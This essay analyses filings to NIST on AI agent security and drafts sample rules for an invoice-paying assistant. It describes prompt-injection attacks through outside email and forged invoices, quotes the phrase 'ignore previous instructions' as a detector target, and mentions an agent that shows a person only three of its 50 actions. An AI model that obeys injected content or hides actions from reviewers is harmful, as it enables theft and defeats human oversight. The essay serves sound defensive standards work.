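TechNet makes the fullest case for outcome rules. It asks NIST to define secure operation "in measurable terms" and let developers choose how to achieve it. Its suggested measures include resistance to prompt injection, time to detect abnormal behaviour, and effectiveness of containment. NIST could raise the targets as defences improved without rewriting the whole framework. Developers would have to demonstrate security instead of completing a checklist.

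TechNet cites aviation, where regulators moved from uniform restrictions and waivers to requirements that depend on the risk of the operation. This is a good precedent for flexible rules, but it does not help much with measuring security. TechNet calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security, so the rules it prefers depend on tests that do not yet work well. Its members develop and deploy agents and would pay for any redesign a mandate required.

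Anthropic (2026) warns that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. The company sells coding agents, browsing agents and tools for other developers, and one required pattern would not suit them all. But it also writes that security architectures relying on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail, and that the software around the model determines how much damage a failure can do. It adds that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to pay arbitrary recipients, a point that a standards committee could easily turn into a structural requirement.

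Wallsten and Oh Lam report that ACT, an association of app developers, warned against guidance that assumes every developer has the resources of a giant company. They add that a standard built around one architecture favours firms whose products already match it. Calling the standard voluntary would not prevent this, because courts, government buyers and insurers may treat it as the measure of reasonable care. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think any one company could currently dictate the result, since the filers come from so many parts of the industry.

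### Limits outside the model

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest, including the use of deterministic controls. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the filing from Amazon's cloud business, gives priority to deterministic controls outside the model. It calls them a "security box" that governs which tools an agent can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a version of the filing from the AI search company Perplexity, include among their layers of defence deterministic enforcement for high-consequence actions. Wallsten and Oh Lam found similar requests from the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike.

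Amazon sells a product that provides such a box, so it has a commercial interest in recommending one. Anthropic's statement is better evidence because model developers have less to gain from admitting that their models need outside limits.

TechNet, like FDD, wants to prevent unauthorised tool calls and give agents only the access they need. They differ more over whether security requirements should be binding. FDD would make compliance a condition of federal purchases, while TechNet wants agencies to consider security when they buy but opposes "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". A structural rule could give both groups much of the substance they want, but they would still disagree about whether to make it binding.

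The five mixed rules below are examples for the invoice assistant. All their wording and numbers are invented, even where an adviser has proposed the general form of a clause.

### A structural rule that names no pattern

> Content that an outsider could have written shall not start a payment, select the account that receives it, or raise the payment above the amount on the matching purchase order. Software that no language model can override shall enforce this rule. The assistant shall complete at least 95 percent of a set of legitimate invoice tasks.

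The Frontier Model Forum's June brief describes a rule of this form for higher-risk uses, under which no agent should be able to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally at once. For an email agent, it suggests letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, restricting its access to the inbox, or letting it send only to approved recipients. That rule is meant to protect private data, but an assistant with no private data to leak could still pay a forged invoice, so the clause above deals with payments directly.

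An auditor would trace each path from the inbox to the payment tool, find out who can change the supplier register and the purchase orders, and try to break the property.

A firm could comply on paper by defining "outsider" too narrowly. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the think tank CNAS, illustrates a known weakness of fixed plans with an agent that replies to Bob at an address an attacker has planted in Bob's email. It proposes accepting only approved contacts or any address at the organisation's own domain. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account would pass the domain check. Similarly, a vendor might trust everything from a known supplier's domain and then pay whoever had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

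A better design could qualify immediately unless it replaced deterministic limits with specialised agents, which the clause's second sentence would forbid. AWS expects that such agents may eventually replace some of these limits. The restriction is sensible today, but it is a design choice inside a structural rule, and the committee should be ready to revisit it.

### An outcome rule with a deemed-to-satisfy design

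> Independent testers who know how the assistant works shall make 10,000 injection attempts, revising their attacks as they go. At most ten attempts may cause a payment that the user did not request. The assistant shall complete at least 95 percent of a set of legitimate invoice tasks. An assistant built and configured as Annex A describes meets these requirements without being tested.

Annex A would detail the sample design clause for the invoice assistant, including the fixed list of actions and the reader that returns only three fields. It would add a payment tool that takes the account from the supplier register and checks the amount against a purchase order.

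Among the filings, two banking groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, came closest to proposing that following an example should count as proof of compliance. Cybersecurity Dive quotes them asking for practical examples and "illustrative validation approaches" that do not prescribe a single implementation. They wanted this guidance to be voluntary and did not ask for examples to count as proof. In Europe, firms that follow harmonised standards already receive a similar presumption of compliance.

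Annex A would help the small developers that ACT represents, since they could copy a design instead of paying for 10,000 attacks. An auditor would compare their code and settings with the annex. For developers who don't use the annex, the auditor would read the records of every test, including failed ones.

A vendor might follow the annex's diagram but let the "invoice number" field hold 500 characters of free text, which a planning model then reads. The annex therefore has to fix the format of each field. Having two routes also gives an insecure product two chances to pass. If each route wrongly accepts it 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is

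1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent.

A better design could use the test route immediately and be added to the annex later. But if somebody breaks the Annex A design, the committee has to remove it quickly, and many vendors will need a repair or a test at the same time. Including several designs in the annex would reduce that risk. It would also reduce the commercial advantage that Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a firm to gain if its design becomes the standard.

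Showing compliance through testing is hardest where failures would do the most harm. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. The researchers meant reliability in general, but if a committee applied the upper figure to prompt injections, testers would need about 300,000 injection attempts in a row that all failed to support it, even if future attacks resembled the ones they tried.

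### A design rule with documented exceptions

> A language model that reads mail from outsiders shall have no tool that can send, pay or delete. It shall pass information to other models only in fixed fields, which ordinary software shall check. A vendor may depart from this rule if it documents which function requires the departure and shows that another control protects equally well. Each exception requires an independent assessor's approval and lapses after 12 months.

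The first two sentences turn Cheng and Tsao's baseline into a requirement. The exceptions are an addition, modelled on the payment-card industry's customised approach.

Most of the audit is quick, because the auditor can list each model's tools and look at the fields. Judging whether another control protects "equally well" takes far more skill, and a vendor could support a weak claim with a good score on a fixed list of old attacks.

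In Cheng and Tsao's experiment, software searched the reader's summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It ran in audit mode, recording what it found but letting every summary through, so that they could measure how much injected content remained. They say a production system would reject or clean the flagged summaries. If a vendor left the checker in audit mode, its presence on the architecture diagram could satisfy an inattentive auditor even though it blocked nothing. The clause should therefore require the software to reject bad fields as well as check them.

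Vendors would have to request exceptions for new designs. Conflux, for example, would probably need one because it checks permissions instead of separating the reader. If many vendors requested the same exception, the committee would learn that its rule was out of date, much as TSA did from pipeline operators' 380 requests. Meanwhile, vendors that could not afford the paperwork would keep building the old design.

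### Stricter rules as the possible harm rises

TechNet, Anthropic, AWS and Mallah all want safeguards to depend on what an agent can do, although they disagree about much else. Mallah would grade each agent by its autonomy, its authority, the harm it could cause and the environment it runs in. A simpler scale for the invoice assistant could use money:

| What the assistant can do | Draft requirement |
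|---|---|
| Read and sort mail, and draft replies | The operator shall assess the risk and keep test records. |
| Pay up to $500 a day | The structural clause applies. The vendor shall run an automated adaptive test after every change. |
| Pay more than $500 a day | Both requirements above apply. Independent testers shall attack the assistant every year, and an employee shall approve the account and amount of each payment. |

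An auditor should start with the permissions the bank has given the assistant, because the vendor's description may be out of date. She should also add up the limits of all the assistants a company runs. Otherwise, a company could stay in the middle tier by splitting its payments among ten assistants, each with a limit of $500.

Even a correct total for each company can miss a weakness that companies share. If one attack worked on 10,000 customers of the same vendor, a thief could steal $5 million in a day without exceeding any customer's limit. Mallah raises this problem of correlated failure among agents that share a model. A vendor's tier should therefore depend on both how many customers it has and how much each can lose.

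Human approval can also be paper compliance. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions but shows a person only three, which gives an illusion of oversight. The top tier avoids this by requiring human approval of every payment, which causes more interruptions.

A graded rule can reward better designs by allowing agents that use them to do more. The security agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks offers no such reward. AWS proposes giving agents more autonomy as their recommendations prove reliable. A good record is reasonable evidence of competence, but 10,000 correct payments on honest invoices show little about how an agent handles a forged one. An attacker could also wait until the agent's payment limit rises before submitting a forged invoice. Moving to a higher tier should therefore depend on the agent's design and on adaptive tests as well as a clean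 record. AWS also expects to keep some limits permanently, for actions with unacceptable consequences.

### An expiry or review date

> Annex A and the instructions to testers expire three years after publication unless the committee renews them and publishes its reasons. The committee may suspend a design in Annex A at any time after a successful attack. An assistant's certificate expires after one year, or when its model, tools or detectors change. The rule that outsiders must not choose the account for a payment does not expire.

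Advisers have asked for parts of this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports a request that NIST develop standards early and that they be "iterated frequently". FDD wants new tests after significant updates. Mallah's proposal that permissions expire by default applies to each agent's permissions, not to the text of the standard. The fixed dates are only examples.

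The auditor compares the versions on the certificate with the versions in use. The clause covers any change of model because a vendor may try to describe a new model as a minor update. The committee could also renew an old annex without examining new attacks. Publishing its reasons would at least let outsiders see what it had considered.

Committees are often late, as NIST has been with its overlays for AI. If an entire standard lapsed automatically, a missed meeting could leave customers with no protection. Under this clause, vendors would lose the shortcut of Annex A and have to take the test, but they would still have to protect payments. If someone developed a better design, the committee would have to consider it by a known date. But companies might postpone a redesign during the annex's last year while they wait for the new one.

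### Four assistants and their verdicts

These rules can give different results for the same product. Suppose independent testers make 10,000 attempts against each of four imaginary assistants, all of which complete enough legitimate tasks. The design rule is the one above without its exceptions, and the last column shows the outcome rule with Annex A as an alternative to the test.

| Assistant and test result | Design rule | Structural rule | Test alone | Test or Annex A |
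|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reader, but the account number comes from the mail; 3,000 thefts | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Built to Annex A, but pays some invoices twice; 200 unrequested payments | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| One model reads mail and chooses payments, with good detectors; 4 thefts | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One model, but the payment tool accepts only a supplier the employee named, the registered account and an unpaid purchase order; no thefts | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

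The assistant that takes account numbers from the mail has the same fault as the agent that replied to the false Bob. The component that reads the mail has no tools and returns a correctly formatted account number, so the assistant satisfies the design rule even though it sends money to thieves.

The Annex A assistant is well separated but failed the red-team test. The testers re-sent old invoices under new numbers, and the assistant paid the genuine supplier again. Each payment stayed within the purchase order, so the structural clause did not forbid it. The drafter had missed this fault, which is less serious than theft because the company can ask its supplier for the money back. A programmer could fix it by marking each purchase order as paid. But if following Annex A exempts the vendor from testing, the fault may go unnoticed until customers find it. Even a deemed-to-satisfy design should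 therefore face a short test.

The single-model assistant with good detectors passes the test without any separation. Its measured attack success rate is 0.04 percent. If that rate held, a thief who sent 1,000 messages to the vendor's customers would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one payment. Customers might reasonably accept this risk with a limit of $20 per payment, but probably not with a limit of $20,000. An assessor could also admit this assistant under the design rule's exceptions by accepting the test result as proof of equal protection, so the verdict may depend on who reviews the application.

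The assistant with the restricted payment tool protects payments best, but it fails the design rule. If a standard required both the structural property and the test, only this one of the four assistants would pass at first. The Annex A assistant could also pass after the repair.

The design rule still prevents some attacks that the structural clause misses. If the assistant with the restricted payment tool can also send mail freely, a stranger's message might make it forward the company's bank statements. The structural clause covers only payments, so it would not prevent this, but the design rule takes the sending tool away from any model that reads outside mail. A committee that prefers structural rules therefore has to list every privileged action it wants to restrict, and it will probably forget some.
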